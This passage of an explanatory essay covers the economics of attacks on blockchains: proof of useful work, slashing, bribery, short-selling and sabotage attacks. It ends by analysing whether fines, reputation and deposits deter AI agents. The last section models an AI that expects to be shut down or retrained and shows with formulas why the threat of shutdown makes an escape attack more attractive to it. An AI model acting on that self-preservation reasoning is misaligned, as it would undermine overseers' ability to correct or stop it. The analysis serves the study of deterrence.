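Bitcoin's puzzles have no use outside Bitcoin. In proof of useful work, the computation that adds blocks also does a job that somebody will pay for, such as running an AI model. Critics object that an attacker could sell the useful output and so be "paid to attack". Pass (2026) argues in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* that competition among honest miners cancels this advantage. Pass wrote the paper while consulting for Pearl Research Labs. The Pearl Network, a recently launched blockchain, uses proof of useful work.

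Suppose it costs $1 to run a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, for the time it takes to add a block. In Pass's illustration, a GPU that does AI work and mining at the same time is less efficient at each, producing 0.77 units of AI output and 0.77 units of mining power. If a full unit of AI output sells for $1, selling the AI output brings in $0.77 and reduces the cost of mining to $0.23. That is about $0.30 per unit of mining power, compared with $1 for ordinary mining.

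A 70% drop in the price of mining power, from $1 to $0.30 per unit, leaves the cost of an attack unchanged because honest miners get the same discount and supply more power. If the block payment is $250,000, they will supply about 833,000 units instead of 250,000. An attacker who needs half the network's power for one block must then pay $125,000, whether for 417,000 units at $0.30 or 125,000 units at $1.

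The same cancellation happens in every equilibrium of the model. Let S be the network's mining power, e the cost of running a GPU, and p the price of AI output. Doing both jobs at once yields 1/α units of AI output and 1/γ units of mining power. When miners who do both break even,

p_block/(γS) + p/α = e

The attacker needs γS/2 GPUs to produce half the network's power. The net cost of each GPU after AI sales is e − p/α, which equals p_block/(γS) by the break-even condition. The attacker's total net cost is therefore p_block/2.

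Pass assumes that the attacker can't cash in the block payments, as would happen if the attack crashed the currency. If the attacker can cash in all of them, the attack's net cost is zero, as it is for Bitcoin. Useful work therefore doesn't make attacks cheaper in this model, but it also doesn't fix the problem Budish identified.

Mining on GPUs may weaken the deterrent that comes from the risk of losing the machines' value. After a crash, a GPU can go back to running AI models, while a Bitcoin chip is scrap. Pass replies that Bitcoin miners own an estimated $50 billion in coins and only about $20 billion in machines, so most of what they would lose in a crash is coins. This gives existing miners a reason not to attack, but an outsider may own no coins.

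Someone who already runs many GPUs could also redirect them to an attack without buying anything, at least while only some of the world's GPUs are mining. But a GPU attack would be harder to prepare in secret. A manufacturer or a state could stockpile Bitcoin chips unnoticed, while anyone who left GPUs idle would lose the income they could be earning. Pass leaves a formal model of these effects to later work.

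### How slashing works

Slashing is another way to take an attacker's capital. A proof-of-stake system can confiscate the deposits of validators (the participants who approve blocks) if they cheat, without touching anyone else's deposit, but it needs proof of which validators cheated.

Ethereum uses signatures to prove which validators are guilty. Validators holding at least two-thirds of the stake must sign a block before it becomes final. Suppose validators have staked 900 coins in total, and an attacker gets the network to finalize two conflicting blocks that send the same money to different people. Each block needs signatures from validators holding 600 coins, which makes 1,200 for both. Only 900 coins are staked, so validators holding at least 300 of them must have signed both blocks. An honest validator never does this, so the double signatures prove guilt, and the system can slash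 those coins.

Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024), in *STAKESURE*, use a simple test to decide whether such a system is secure:

cost of corruption > profit from corruption

The cost of corruption is the least an attacker must lose to succeed, including bribes. The profit from corruption is the most an attacker could gain, including from bets on the currency's price. A system passes the test for security if the cost exceeds the profit. In June 2023, Ethereum held about $410 billion in assets but validators had staked only $33 billion, which suggests that it fails this test.

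Deb and colleagues reply that an attacker couldn't steal all $410 billion. Double-spending is profitable when somebody acts on a payment outside the blockchain, as an exchange does when it hands over dollars. The profit from corruption therefore depends on how much an attacker can double-spend before others notice, and exchanges can reduce that profit by waiting longer before they treat a payment as final.

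### Why a price fall doesn't stop bribery

Deb and colleagues show that an outsider can bribe validators to take part in an attack at almost no cost, even if their stake would become worthless afterward.

Suppose a blockchain has no slashing, and each validator has staked $100 and earns $5 for honest work. An attacker offers $6 to anyone who joins an attack that fails and $1 to anyone who joins an attack that succeeds. If the attack succeeds, the coins become worthless.

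| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Validator refuses the bribe | $105 | $0 |
| Validator accepts the bribe | $106 | $1 |

Accepting the bribe pays a validator $1 more whether or not the attack succeeds. If a third of the validators accept, the attack succeeds, and they each end up with $1 instead of $105. The attacker has spent $1 for every $100 of stake it corrupted, and could have offered less. The argument depends on each validator being too small to decide the outcome alone, which is more plausible with thousands of validators than with ten.

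The price fall doesn't deter validators from accepting the bribe, because it affects all of them equally, including those who refuse. Slashing takes money only from those who accept, so the bribe would have to exceed the $100 stake. This raises the cost of corruption from almost nothing to a third of all stake, or $11 billion at Ethereum's 2023 level.

### When a system can punish only the guilty

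Deterring attackers by slashing assumes that the system can slash them in time. Budish and colleagues ask when that is possible. They call an attack "cheap" if the attacker suffers no economic loss afterwards, and "expensive due to collapse" if honest participants lose money too. Ideally, every successful attack would be expensive without a collapse, because the system would take only the attacker's resources.

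Whether a system can achieve this depends on how reliable its network is and whether honest participants stay online. The table uses the standard assumption that the system must keep working whenever the attacker has less than a third of the resources.

| Honest participants | Message delays | Attackers the system can't selectively punish |
|---|---|---|
| May go offline | Have a known limit | Those with half the resources or more |
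| Always online | Have no known limit | Those with a third or more |
| Always online | Have a known limit | Those with two-thirds or more |

Suppose two groups, X and Y, each hold half of the system's resources. The system must keep working when participants go offline, so each group has to be able to continue without hearing from the other. The members of X are dishonest. They cut themselves off, build their own version of the record, and release it later. Someone who joins then sees two conflicting versions, each of which looks like the work of honest people who heard nothing from the other group. Any rule that punished X would also punish X if its members were honest and Y's were dishonest.

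This result applies to Bitcoin and any other system that accepts the longest record, including those that use stake. For targeted punishment, Ethereum therefore needed both the move from computing power to stake and the rule that two-thirds of the stake must sign.

In a network of three equal groups, X and Z are honest, Y is dishonest, and messages between X and Z are badly delayed. Y cooperates with each honest group while pretending to have heard nothing from the other. It looks to X as if Z has failed and the remaining two-thirds of the participants should carry on. Z concludes the same about X, so the two groups approve conflicting payments. By the time their messages get through, Y has withdrawn its stake and sold it, so even a collapse in the price can't hurt Y.

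The last result is more encouraging. If honest validators stay online and the longest possible message delay is known, Budish and colleagues can design a system that punishes any attacker with less than two-thirds of the stake. An attacker with 60 of 100 coins, for example, can't reach two-thirds alone, so honest validators must take part in approving every block. Their participation, together with an extra round of voting, ensures that proof of any double signing reaches all honest validators quickly. Validators who want to withdraw must wait longer than the longest delay, so the attacker's coins are still there when the proof arrives.

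The system then slashes at least a third of the stake, which leaves the attacker with at most about 27 coins and the honest validators with 40. The honest validators, now the majority, agree on a corrected record and restart the system from it. An attacker with two-thirds or more of the stake could approve blocks without honest validators and withdraw the coins used in the attack before anyone could slash them. Budish concludes that deterring an attacker this large requires something outside the system, such as courts.

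These proofs support some of Ethereum's design choices, including the long wait before validators can withdraw and the penalties for going offline. The two-thirds limit can be raised, but that makes it easier to halt the system. If a block needed signatures from 90% of the stake, the system could punish attackers holding up to almost 90% of the stake, but anyone with slightly more than 10% could stop it from approving blocks.

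### Where the attacker's motive matters

The three theorems hold whatever the attacker wants, because Budish and colleagues treat attackers as Byzantine and do not model their motives. They measure the attacker's losses inside the system but not its possible gains elsewhere. The theorems can therefore establish that an attacker with 60% of the stake will lose a third of all the coins, but not that this loss will deter the attack.

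The cost estimates are also largely independent of motive, because a thief and a hostile government need the same machines and pay the same electricity bills. Budish's first equation assumes a profit motive only for honest miners. Cheap AI labour changes these estimates little, because a majority attack mostly uses up electricity, hardware or stake.

The attacker's motive matters when a designer compares these costs with V_attack or with the profit from corruption. V_attack should include a saboteur's v, but v has no market price. Motive matters even more when security relies on the attacker's fear of losing the machines, because a collapse that would cost a thief money is what a saboteur wants.

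Slashing can punish attackers whom the law can't reach, but Deb and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious attacker may accept the loss and attack anyway. They therefore propose insurance that would use slashed coins, which existing systems destroy, to compensate the people whose payments the attacker reversed. Insured users would then get their money back whatever the attacker's motive, as long as the slashing works.

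Neither slashing nor this insurance does much against an attacker who stops the system. Anyone with more than a third of Ethereum's stake can prevent new blocks from becoming final by refusing to sign them. This leaves no proof of guilt, because a validator that refuses to sign looks the same as one that has lost power. Ethereum therefore takes coins from silent validators only gradually.

Budish calculates that stopping Ethereum for a day would cost an attacker 0.09% of the honest validators' stake, and stopping it for a week would cost 4.68%. If honest validators had staked $33 billion, that would be about $30 million for a day and $1.5 billion for a week. The attacker would need to stake more than $16.5 billion, but would get most of it back if ether's price held. A thief would gain little money by stopping payments. But a saboteur could shut down the system for a week for about a seventh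 of the $11 billion an attacker would lose to slashing for a double-spend.

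## Attackers who gain when the system fails

A thief would earn little by shutting down Ethereum for a week, so anyone who paid $1.5 billion to do it would need another motive. *The Economics of Bitcoin Mining, or Bitcoin in the Presence of Adversaries* (Kroll, Davey and Felten, 2013) introduced the term "Goldfinger attack" for an attack on a currency by someone whose reward lies outside it. The name comes from the 1964 film *Goldfinger*, in which the villain plans to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive so that his own gold will be worth more.

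A government might want to block cryptocurrency payments to enforce the law or stop money laundering. A protest movement might attack the currency for political reasons. A speculator might sell the currency short, which means borrowing coins, selling them, and buying them back after the price falls.

In 2013, all bitcoins together were worth a little over $1 billion. Kroll and colleagues thought that protesters couldn't afford an attack and that speculators couldn't place a large enough bet to pay for one. That left governments as the most plausible attackers, since the police had few other ways to stop people from buying illegal goods with Bitcoin.

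### The price of keeping a saboteur away

They model the attack as a game between two players. Auric values destroying the currency at v. Bond represents the currency's users, who value it at B. Bond first decides how much to pay miners, and the miners spend that amount on computing. Auric then either outspends them and destroys the currency or does nothing.

The currency survives only if Bond pays at least v, which is worthwhile for Bond only if v is less than B. Kroll and colleagues compare this payment to a tax because the computing it buys has no other use.

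In practice, Bond has to guess v. Suppose users value the currency at $100 million and believe v is equally likely to be anything between zero and some maximum. If the maximum is $40 million, Bond should pay $40 million, and the currency is safe. If the maximum is $200 million, Bond should pay only $50 million, which leaves a 75% chance that Auric destroys the currency. A higher payment would save the currency more often but would use up too much of its value.

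Auric might also succeed by bluffing. If users believe an attack is coming, they may sell their coins. The price then falls, so miners earn less and switch off machines. This makes the currency cheaper to attack, which gives the remaining users more reason to sell.

### Ford and Böhme's argument

A short seller wants only money, so v is zero. Ford and Böhme use this attacker to argue that an open system has no real security if it is secure only against profit-seekers.

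The argument rests on three assumptions. First, anyone can join the system under a cheap, anonymous identity, so nobody can count on the police to find an attacker. Second, somebody outside the system can raise about as much money as the system is worth, at least for a short time. Third, some behavior that loses money inside the system would make it fail, or at least make it more likely to fail. A system without this weakness would be secure against Byzantine attackers and would gain nothing from assuming that people seek profit.

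Suppose breaking a system would cost an attacker $10 million within that system, so the designer concludes that no profit-seeker would do it. The attacker joins, follows the rules for as long as necessary, and gradually sells short $100 million worth of the system's currency in an outside market. Then the attacker breaks the system. If the currency's price falls by 30%, the short sale earns $30 million, leaving a profit of $20 million.

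Even with a 50% chance of success, the attack earns $5 million on average, provided the price doesn't change when the attack fails. The attacker can place the bet cheaply because other traders greatly underestimate the chance that the system will fail.

This person is seeking profit but looks Byzantine to the designer, who sees the $10 million loss and not the bet. Ford and Böhme conclude that profit-seeking and Byzantine attackers are equivalent in an open system, so designers might as well defend against Byzantine attackers from the start.

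The outside reward can come from sources other than a short sale. According to *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (2025), the blockchain network Qubic announced a "51% takeover" of the currency Monero in August 2025 and said it used the coins it mined to buy back its own token.

### How well the assumptions hold

Anyone can join Bitcoin or Ethereum anonymously, but a short seller also needs a market to bet in, and the largest ones check their customers' identities. Wang, Wu and Neumueller (2026), in *LASB*, estimate that an attacker on Bitcoin could take at most $80 million out of decentralised exchanges, compared with $2.1 billion from the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's futures market. An attacker who wants a large profit therefore has to give up some anonymity. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, says that organising such an attack would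 probably count as market manipulation in the United States. Bitcoin has no penalty of its own for the attack, but the regulators of the market where the attacker bets could punish people within their reach.

However large a currency is, someone outside it could raise the money to attack it. But an attacker who hopes to profit by betting against the currency also needs people to take the other side of the bet. When Kroll and colleagues wrote in 2013, too few people would have taken it. By December 2025, traders on unregulated exchanges were buying and selling $1.7 trillion of Bitcoin futures a month, according to the blog post *Sabotaging Bitcoin* (2025). Ford and Böhme expected this, arguing that markets for betting on a system develop as the system grows, so its success makes it a better target.

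The argument assumes that some money-losing behaviour would break the system, which is true almost by definition of any system that relies on a profit-based guarantee. This assumption does not specify how much the attacker would lose. If breaking the system in the example cost $40 million instead of $10 million, the same bet would leave the attacker $10 million worse off. The argument therefore shows that an outside bet can make a profit-based guarantee fail, but whether a particular guarantee fails depends on the cost of sabotage and the size of the bet.

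Ford and Böhme describe their argument as a rough, informal sketch. They exempt closed systems and national currencies with verified users, as well as any system that pays people to join but expects most of them to behave honestly afterward. Such a system relies on honesty for its security and uses profit only to attract members.

### Cheaper ways to stop a blockchain

Budish's estimates assume that an attacker must outspend the honest miners. Later work describes two ways to spend less, both of which exploit the miners' desire for profit.

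*BDoS* (Mirkin, Klages-Mundt and colleagues, 2019) shows that an attacker could make honest miners stop mining. Miners pay for electricity before they know whether their next block will count. If an attacker can credibly threaten to make some of their blocks worthless, their expected income falls, and they switch off once it no longer covers the electricity. In March 2020, Bitcoin miners earned about $1.47 for every $1 of electricity, so mining would have become unprofitable if they had expected to lose about a third of their income.

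Mirkin and colleagues estimated that an attacker with 21% of Bitcoin's computing power could have made every profit-seeking miner at the time stop mining. The attacker could then have stopped too, leaving the blockchain frozen at no further cost. Miners who cared about Bitcoin's future would have had little reason to keep mining, because in the model each miner gains even more by stopping when the others continue.

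The 21% figure is old and changes with the profitability of mining. A blockchain can reduce the danger by paying miners something for blocks that lose to a competing block. Proof of stake largely avoids the danger because validators would save little on electricity by stopping.

Attackers can instead bribe validators or miners. Deb and colleagues showed that an outsider could corrupt small validators for $1 each when there is no slashing, and Newman applies similar reasoning to Bitcoin miners. Budish estimates the cost of compensating miners for everything they would lose in a crash. But a briber needs to compensate each miner only for the expected loss caused by that miner's own decision to join. A miner who expects to earn $1 million in future, and thinks joining raises the attack's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, loses only $1,000 on average by joining.

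In Newman's main example, the miners who accept bribes together have 60% of the computing power, and none has more than 5%. Rewriting the last day of Bitcoin payments would cost the attacker $310 million on average at 2023 prices, compared with about $30 billion to compensate miners in full. The attacker would still have to be able to pay up to $60 billion, because miners need larger bribes when the attack might fail. Smaller miners accept smaller bribes, so spreading mining among many people, which designers usually want, makes this attack cheaper.

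*On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails* (Leshno, Pass and Shi, 2024) considers miners so small that none of them affects the outcome. The attacker has to offer them only slightly more than the normal payment for each block, and gets almost all of it back by collecting the normal payments on the new record. A saboteur who makes the coins worthless can't get this money back, but the attack still costs only about one normal payment per block, or $250,000 at the rate Budish uses.

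Miners' past behaviour suggests that many would look after their own interests. In 2022, Poolin, a pool whose members mine together and share their earnings, stopped letting members withdraw their money. Wang and colleagues report that about half of its computing power soon left. Newman notes that miners did not leave another pool, F2Pool, in large numbers when it manipulated the timestamps on its blocks. That manipulation earned F2Pool's members slightly more at the expense of the network.

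Slashing makes such bribes expensive, but according to Newman, only if validators don't expect the attack to reduce the price of ether. If they are certain that it will succeed and make their coins worthless, slashing takes nothing of value from them. A saboteur might convincingly threaten to make the coins worthless, though a thief who wants to keep them can't.

### Turning a crash into cash

In a 2024 paper, *Options and Futures Imperil Bitcoin's Security*, Farokhnia and Goharshady argued that short selling already made an attack on Bitcoin profitable. They estimated that the machines needed for a majority of Bitcoin's mining power would cost $6.77 billion. Each year, people traded more than a thousand times that amount in options and futures, which are contracts for betting on Bitcoin's price. *Sabotaging Bitcoin* accepts their technical account of the attack but argues that the attacker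 would struggle to collect the profit.

Trading volume overstates how much one person can bet, because traders may buy and sell the same contract many times. Open interest, the total value of contracts outstanding at any moment, is a better guide. The blog post considers an attacker with 30% of the computing power, who might need more than a month to succeed and would have to keep the bet open throughout. The attack would cost about $7.5 billion. To earn twice that from a 20% fall in price, the attacker would have to bet against $83 billion worth of bitcoin. Open interest in Bitcoin options peaked at about $56 billion that year.

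The attacker might also lose the bet before the attack succeeds. Speculators usually put down only part of a bet's value as a deposit, called margin. If they deposit $10 for every $100 they bet on a falling price, an 8% rise leaves $2 of the deposit, and an exchange that requires a $2 deposit closes the bet. If someone had placed such a bet on the first of each month in 2025, the exchange would have closed nine of the twelve within the month.

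A successful attack can also cause a crash so sudden that the losing traders cannot pay. Exchanges then reduce the winners' bets, as many did in October 2025 after closing more than $19 billion in losing positions. An attacker with enormous winnings would probably lose much of them this way.

A large mining pool already has the machines, so it could attack for less than $2 billion by the post's estimate. Most of that cost is income the pool would lose because the coin's price would be lower. Others would notice, since 30% of the network's computing power would seem to disappear, and the largest drop in the previous year was 16%. According to the post, however, a miner with worn-out machines might consider an attack shortly before 2028, when the number of new coins per block will halve.

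Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by modelling how traders would react. They estimate that a majority attack on Bitcoin would have cost $24.1 billion on January 8, 2026, and that the attacker could have cashed in about $1.02 billion. The bet against Bitcoin would have required $15.3 billion of new contracts in a week, three times the largest weekly increase between 2020 and 2025. In their simulations, professional traders typically noticed the unusual bet within 80 minutes and stopped trading, and none of the 10,000 attacks made a profit.

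The simulations are weaker evidence than they seem from those numbers. Wang and colleagues fitted them to the 2022 collapse of the exchange FTX, then tested them mainly against the same event, which wasn't an attack on a blockchain.

The cost estimate also assumes that the attacker buys the machines. The average cost in Newman's bribery example equals about 1,942 block payments, or $486 million at $250,000 each, which is less than half of the $1.02 billion an attacker could supposedly cash in. Buying a majority of the machines to sell Bitcoin short looks like a terrible investment, but bribing the miners who own them might not be, if they accept such small bribes and believe that the attacker could pay much larger ones.

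### Governments and the price of a stake

A government that wants Bitcoin to stop working doesn't need to find someone to take the other side of a bet, or to withdraw any winnings, so thin markets and margin rules don't protect Bitcoin from it. Wang and colleagues leave such attackers out of their profit estimates but argue that even a government couldn't hide its preparations. It would need about 1.4 million new machines and at least 5.2 gigawatts of power, which is 65 times the level at which American rules require reporting.

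The risk of being noticed deters a speculator, because exchanges can freeze the bet and the police can investigate. A government that prepares an attack within its own borders controls the police there and may also control the power grid. It might not need new machines if it can seize existing ones. According to *Sabotaging Bitcoin*, the network's computing power fell by 51% in less than two months in 2021, when China cracked down on mining. This suggests that one government had roughly half of the network's machines within its reach and could perhaps have seized them instead of driving them out.

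Proof of stake puts a clearer price on an attack. If an attacker must lose a stake worth S dollars to succeed, that requirement stops only those who value the damage at less than S or can't raise S. In the table, S is $11 billion, the slashing loss for a double-spend on Ethereum in 2023. The other figures are invented.

| Attacker | Value of success | Money available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short seller | $1 billion | $20 billion | Stays away, since attacking would lose $10 billion |
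| Protest movement | $50 billion | $10 million | Can't afford the stake |
| Hostile government | $15 billion | $100 billion | Attacks and comes out $4 billion ahead |

Raising S to $16 billion would deter this government. But slashing here takes a third of all stake, so validators would have to lock up $48 billion instead of $33 billion. The designer would also have to know that the government valued the damage at $15 billion.

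The stake is in ether, so its dollar value falls when ether's price does, but the damage an attack could do may not. People also use Ethereum to move stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* (2026) points out that as people move more stablecoins, an attacker has more to gain from disrupting Ethereum, while the cost of attacking it doesn't necessarily rise.

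### Models that mix motives

Real systems may contain honest users, thieves and saboteurs at the same time. The backup service built by Aiyer and colleagues belongs to a family of designs called BAR, for Byzantine, altruistic and rational. These designs usually count colluding profit-seekers as Byzantine, so collusion quickly uses up the number of Byzantine participants they can tolerate.

Another approach, (k,t)-robustness, counts colluding profit-seekers separately from attackers with other goals. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Halpern (2008) explains it with a group of people at a bargaining table. If everyone stays, each gets $2. Anyone who leaves gets $1, and those who remain get nothing. No group of any size can gain by leaving, so the arrangement is safe against profit-seekers. But in a group of 100, a saboteur who gives up $1 by leaving costs the others a total of $198.

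An arrangement is k-resilient if no group of up to k people can gain by breaking the rules. It is t-immune if no group of up to t people can make the others worse off, whatever the group does. A (k,t)-robust arrangement has both properties. The bargaining table is k-resilient for every k but not 1-immune.

Many games have no (k,t)-robust solution, but a trusted mediator can sometimes provide one. Halpern summarises how many participants it takes to replace the mediator by exchanging messages. If participants don't know what the others want, there must be more than 3k + 3t of them, which means at least ten for two colluding profit-seekers and one saboteur. If everyone's aims are known and the group can punish cheating, more than 2k + 3t is enough, or eight in the same example. These conditions reduce the number needed for each profit-seeker from three to two, but each saboteur still requires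 three.

*PREStO* (2019), a framework for comparing blockchain protocols, describes a simpler measure of robustness, the largest share of malicious participants at which profit-seekers still do best by following the rules.

Some protocols try to turn profit-seeking conspirators against one another. *TRAP* (2021) offers conspirators a reward for exposing the plot before it succeeds. *SNARE* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Marsh, 2026), a work in progress, adapts this idea to systems that require about 80% of participants to agree on each decision.

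Suppose there are 101 participants and a decision needs 81 matching votes. Two conflicting decisions would then require at least 61 people to vote for both, just as conflicting blocks on Ethereum require double signatures. Sixty conspirators therefore can't force them through, whatever their goals. This protection requires one extra round of messages and no deposits. Rewards and small deposits raise the limit on conspirators to about 73%, but at most 20 of the 101 participants can then be Byzantine, because a saboteur may have no interest in the reward.

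Any 21 participants can block every decision by refusing to vote, so a saboteur who wants a shutdown needs about a third as many participants as one who wants to create conflicting records.

*Rational Protocol Design*, by Garay, Katz and colleagues, models security as a game between a protocol designer and an outside attacker who pays to corrupt participants. The designer first publishes a protocol, and the attacker then chooses the best way to break it. The attacker gains by learning secrets or falsifying results. If corrupting participants costs enough compared with these gains, the designer can make the protocol secure without limiting how many the attacker may corrupt. If corruption is too cheap, some tasks can't be made secure, but the designer can still look for the protocol that leaves the attacker with the smallest gain.

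Most of these results need only an upper limit on what the attacker values, which could include v. The designer still has to guess that limit, and a wrong guess about motives can make the model useless. Badertscher, Lu and Zikas found in *A Rational Protocol Treatment of 51% Attacks* that an earlier version of the model gave attackers no reason to double-spend, although people had done so repeatedly. The model had this flaw because attackers in it could always earn more by mining honestly for longer.

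Badertscher and colleagues fixed this by giving less weight to earnings far in the future and adding a payoff for replacing part of the record. With figures based on Ethereum Classic, a smaller blockchain that had suffered such attacks, the new model predicted that an attack would be profitable. They also showed that users can deter a profit-seeking attacker by waiting for more blocks before they treat a payment as final, and that they have to wait longer when the payoff is larger.

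### Limiting damage whatever the motive

A Byzantine fault-tolerant system can withstand attackers with any motive, as long as they control less than one-third of it. In an open system, an attacker with enough money can exceed that limit. Leshno and colleagues therefore designed Stubborn Nakamoto, a version of Bitcoin's protocol that protects past payments against an attacker with unlimited money and computing power.

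A Bitcoin computer switches to any longer record, but a computer running Stubborn Nakamoto never reverses a payment it has accepted as final. Before accepting a payment, it waits for twice the longest time a message can take to arrive. It then checks whether another honest computer could have provisionally accepted a conflicting record. If so, it halts. Otherwise it accepts the payment and checks again after the same length of time.

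This makes double-spending impossible, but every payment takes longer and the network must deliver messages within a known time. A powerful attacker can also halt the system, which then can't recover without outside help, such as an agreement among users about which record is correct. Leshno and colleagues point out that some such trade-off is unavoidable, because no protocol can both keep adding payments and guarantee a consistent record against a strong enough attacker.

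Users can also undo an attack by agreeing to change the record. In 2016, Ethereum's users did this to recover money that a thief had taken from a fund called the DAO. Some people kept using the unaltered record, which became Ethereum Classic, so the thief still received 3.6 million of its coins, as *Privacy is Fungibility* (2026) describes. Changing the record also can't cancel an attacker's gains elsewhere, such as from a short sale. Newman adds that a saboteur could attack repeatedly until the blockchain became unusable.

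Longer waits protect against any attacker who can't sustain the attack, whatever their motive, but they inconvenience honest users. Many Bitcoin users treat a payment as final after six blocks, or about an hour. *Sabotaging Bitcoin* calculates that they should wait for 24 blocks, about four hours, to guard against a pool with 30% of the computing power. This change would be hard because much of the software people use to access Bitcoin has the number six built in.

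Merchants and exchanges can also cap their losses. Leshno and colleagues suggest that a merchant accept only payments smaller than the cost of an attack. An exchange that pays out no more than $10 million before deposits become final can lose at most $10 million in a double-spend. The cap limits the loss even if the attackers destroy the money, as the hackers of the Iranian exchange Nobitex did in 2025. But customers with larger sums have to wait, and an attacker who double-spent at ten such exchanges at once could still take $100 million.

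## Whether penalties can deter AI systems

The attackers so far have been people, companies and governments, all of which have something to lose. An AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, may have nothing to lose. It can't legally own property, so a court can't fine it. After a ban, whoever runs it can start another copy, which can register under a new name. Unless somebody ties the agent to money or to a person, the penalty F is zero. An insurer would then have to audit 99.8% of claims made by AI agents.

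How to restore the penalty, F, depends on whose goals the agent pursues. An agent that forges insurance claims because its owner told it to is a tool, and the owner is the attacker. A fine deters that owner as it would any other fraudster. If the agent pursues a goal its owner never gave it, a fine takes nothing from the agent itself, though it still gives the owner a reason to supervise the agent more closely.

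### Finding an owner to fine

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) design a blockchain marketplace in which agents with different owners hire one another. Each agent has a human owner on record, and any agent or tool it creates inherits that owner. When an agent cheats, the owner may lose a deposit or the use of the agent. Ruan and Zhang expect this to make owners keep their agents honest, provided most owners are reasonable.

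The scheme needs a real person who can ultimately be held responsible, but the published registration code asks for the owner's blockchain address, which anyone can create without giving a name. Owners who can't be made to pay have as little to fear from penalties as the insurance claimant with no assets.

### Reputation under a replaceable name

An anonymous agent can still lose its reputation, and with it future customers. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) examines when the threat of that loss is enough to keep the agent honest. Its main example is ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard that gives each agent a public identifier to which customers can attach ratings. The identifier is permanent, but nothing ties it to a person, and the agent's controller can cheaply create another.

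In their model, customers entrust more business to an agent with better ratings and a longer record. Each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or cheats by taking part of the money entrusted to it. After cheating, it pays to re-enter the market and starts again with a much poorer reputation.

Suppose customers entrust an agent with $1,000 per period. With the rates that Gatta and colleagues use in most of their numerical examples, the agent earns a 6% fee for honest work and can take 70% by cheating. It can therefore take $700 now or earn $60 every period. If it values each period's income 10% less than the previous period's, the fees are worth $600 in total, so it gains $100 more by cheating. A more patient agent, which discounts by 5%, values the same fees at $1,200 and stays honest. This calculation assumes that the agent's reputation stays fixed while it is honest, which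 is close to the case that the paper solves exactly. It also ignores the small income the agent would earn under a new name after cheating.

A good reputation can make cheating more tempting. Suppose starting again under a new identity costs $500. The impatient agent with $1,000 of business stays honest, because cheating would earn it only $100 more than honest work. If its reputation grows until customers entrust it with $10,000, cheating earns $1,000 more, enough to cover the new identity. A growing reputation has the opposite effect on the patient agent, because each additional customer adds more to the value of honest work than to the value of cheating.

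An agent generally has less reason to cheat if cheating forces it to start over than if it can keep its old name with a lower rating. If it keeps the name, its long record continues to attract customers. A marketplace therefore gains little from permanent names unless cheating also destroys most of the reputation attached to them.

The exact results apply when ratings change slowly. In the numerical solutions, they become less accurate as each new rating counts for more. A better reputation may then increase temptation at some levels and reduce it at others. The model also leaves out controllers who run many agents and have them rate one another.

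### Deposits and the cost of honest work

A marketplace can also take a deposit, as proof of stake does. Suppose it holds $200 for every $1,000 of business and keeps the deposit if the agent cheats. Cheating then brings in $500 instead of $700. Honest work becomes less profitable too, because the agent could have earned a return on the $200 elsewhere. If that return is 3% per period, the agent's income falls from $60 to $54. The impatient agent values this income at $540, which is more than the $500 from cheating, so it now stays honest. A $100 deposit would have been too small, since cheating would bring in $600 and honest work would be worth $570.

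Deposits can also lower the quality of honest work. In the model, better work brings better ratings and more business, but more business requires a larger deposit. This reduces the reward for extra effort, so agents that would have been honest without a deposit may do worse work. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating. A marketplace can reduce the side effects by paying interest on deposits.

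If the deposit could earn a higher return elsewhere than the agent's discount rate, each extra dollar deposited lowers the value of honest work more than it lowers the value of cheating. In the case that Gatta and colleagues solve exactly, this never leads an honest agent to cheat, because they assume that fees always exceed the cost of the deposit. They leave open what happens when deposits are large enough to make honest work unprofitable.

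Ruan and Zhang calculate that a job worth $100,000 in their marketplace would require a deposit of at least $376,259. They recommend three times that, about $1.13 million.

In this calculation, three agents do the same job and a majority vote decides which result to accept. Ruan and Zhang assume that an honest agent has a 50% chance of noticing a subtle falsification, and that any agent has a 12% chance of being willing to join a conspiracy. If two agents conspire, they can outvote the third, so their cheating always succeeds. Averaging over the possible groups gives a detection rate of 80.5%. A detected cheat loses about a third of its deposit, so the deposit must be nearly four times the gain to deter cheating.

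| Agents doing the job | Chance of detection | Minimum deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Three, judging independently | 80.5% | $376,259 |
| Three, all missing the same things | 48.0% | $631,145 |
| Five, judging independently | 93.4% | $324,293 |

The second row matters because agents that run on the same AI model are likely to make the same mistakes. Using different models would help. Using five agents would also help, but it would raise the cost of the job by about two-thirds.

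These amounts are only illustrations, because the assumed probabilities are guesses. They also depend on a cheat keeping the $100,000 even after detection. If the marketplace could withhold that money, the minimum deposit would fall to about $73,000 under the insurer's formula with c set to zero. But the prototype's default deposits are far smaller. A low-risk task requires about $0.38, which deters cheating only when the gain is below about $0.10. No deposit of any size can deter an attack that the checks never detect.

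Deposits of the recommended size would be expensive for honest agents. At an interest rate of 5% a year, locking up $1.13 million for a month costs about $4,700. An agent that earned a 6% fee on the $100,000 job would make $6,000 and lose most of it to the cost of the deposit.

### An AI that expects to lose anyway

Fines, ratings and deposits deter an agent only if it has something to lose by cheating and can keep it by behaving. That may not be true of an AI that seeks power for a goal of its own, because its developer might shut it down or retrain it after discovering the goal, even if the AI has done nothing wrong.

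With v set to zero, an attacker attacks when (1 − q)g − qF − c exceeds its outside option, which was zero for the insurance claimant. Now suppose an AI is certain to lose F by being shut down unless it attacks, and that an undetected attack would save it. Its outside option is −F, so it attacks when

(1 − q)g − qF − c > −F

Adding F to both sides gives

(1 − q)(g + F) > c

F now counts in favour of an attack, because an AI with more to lose from a shutdown gains more by escaping one. An inspector could still deter the AI by detecting nearly every attempt, but the necessary detection rate, 1 − c/(g + F), approaches 100% as F grows.

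Few AIs would be completely certain of a shutdown. If s is the chance that the AI loses F despite behaving well, it attacks when

(1 − q)g + (s − q)F > c

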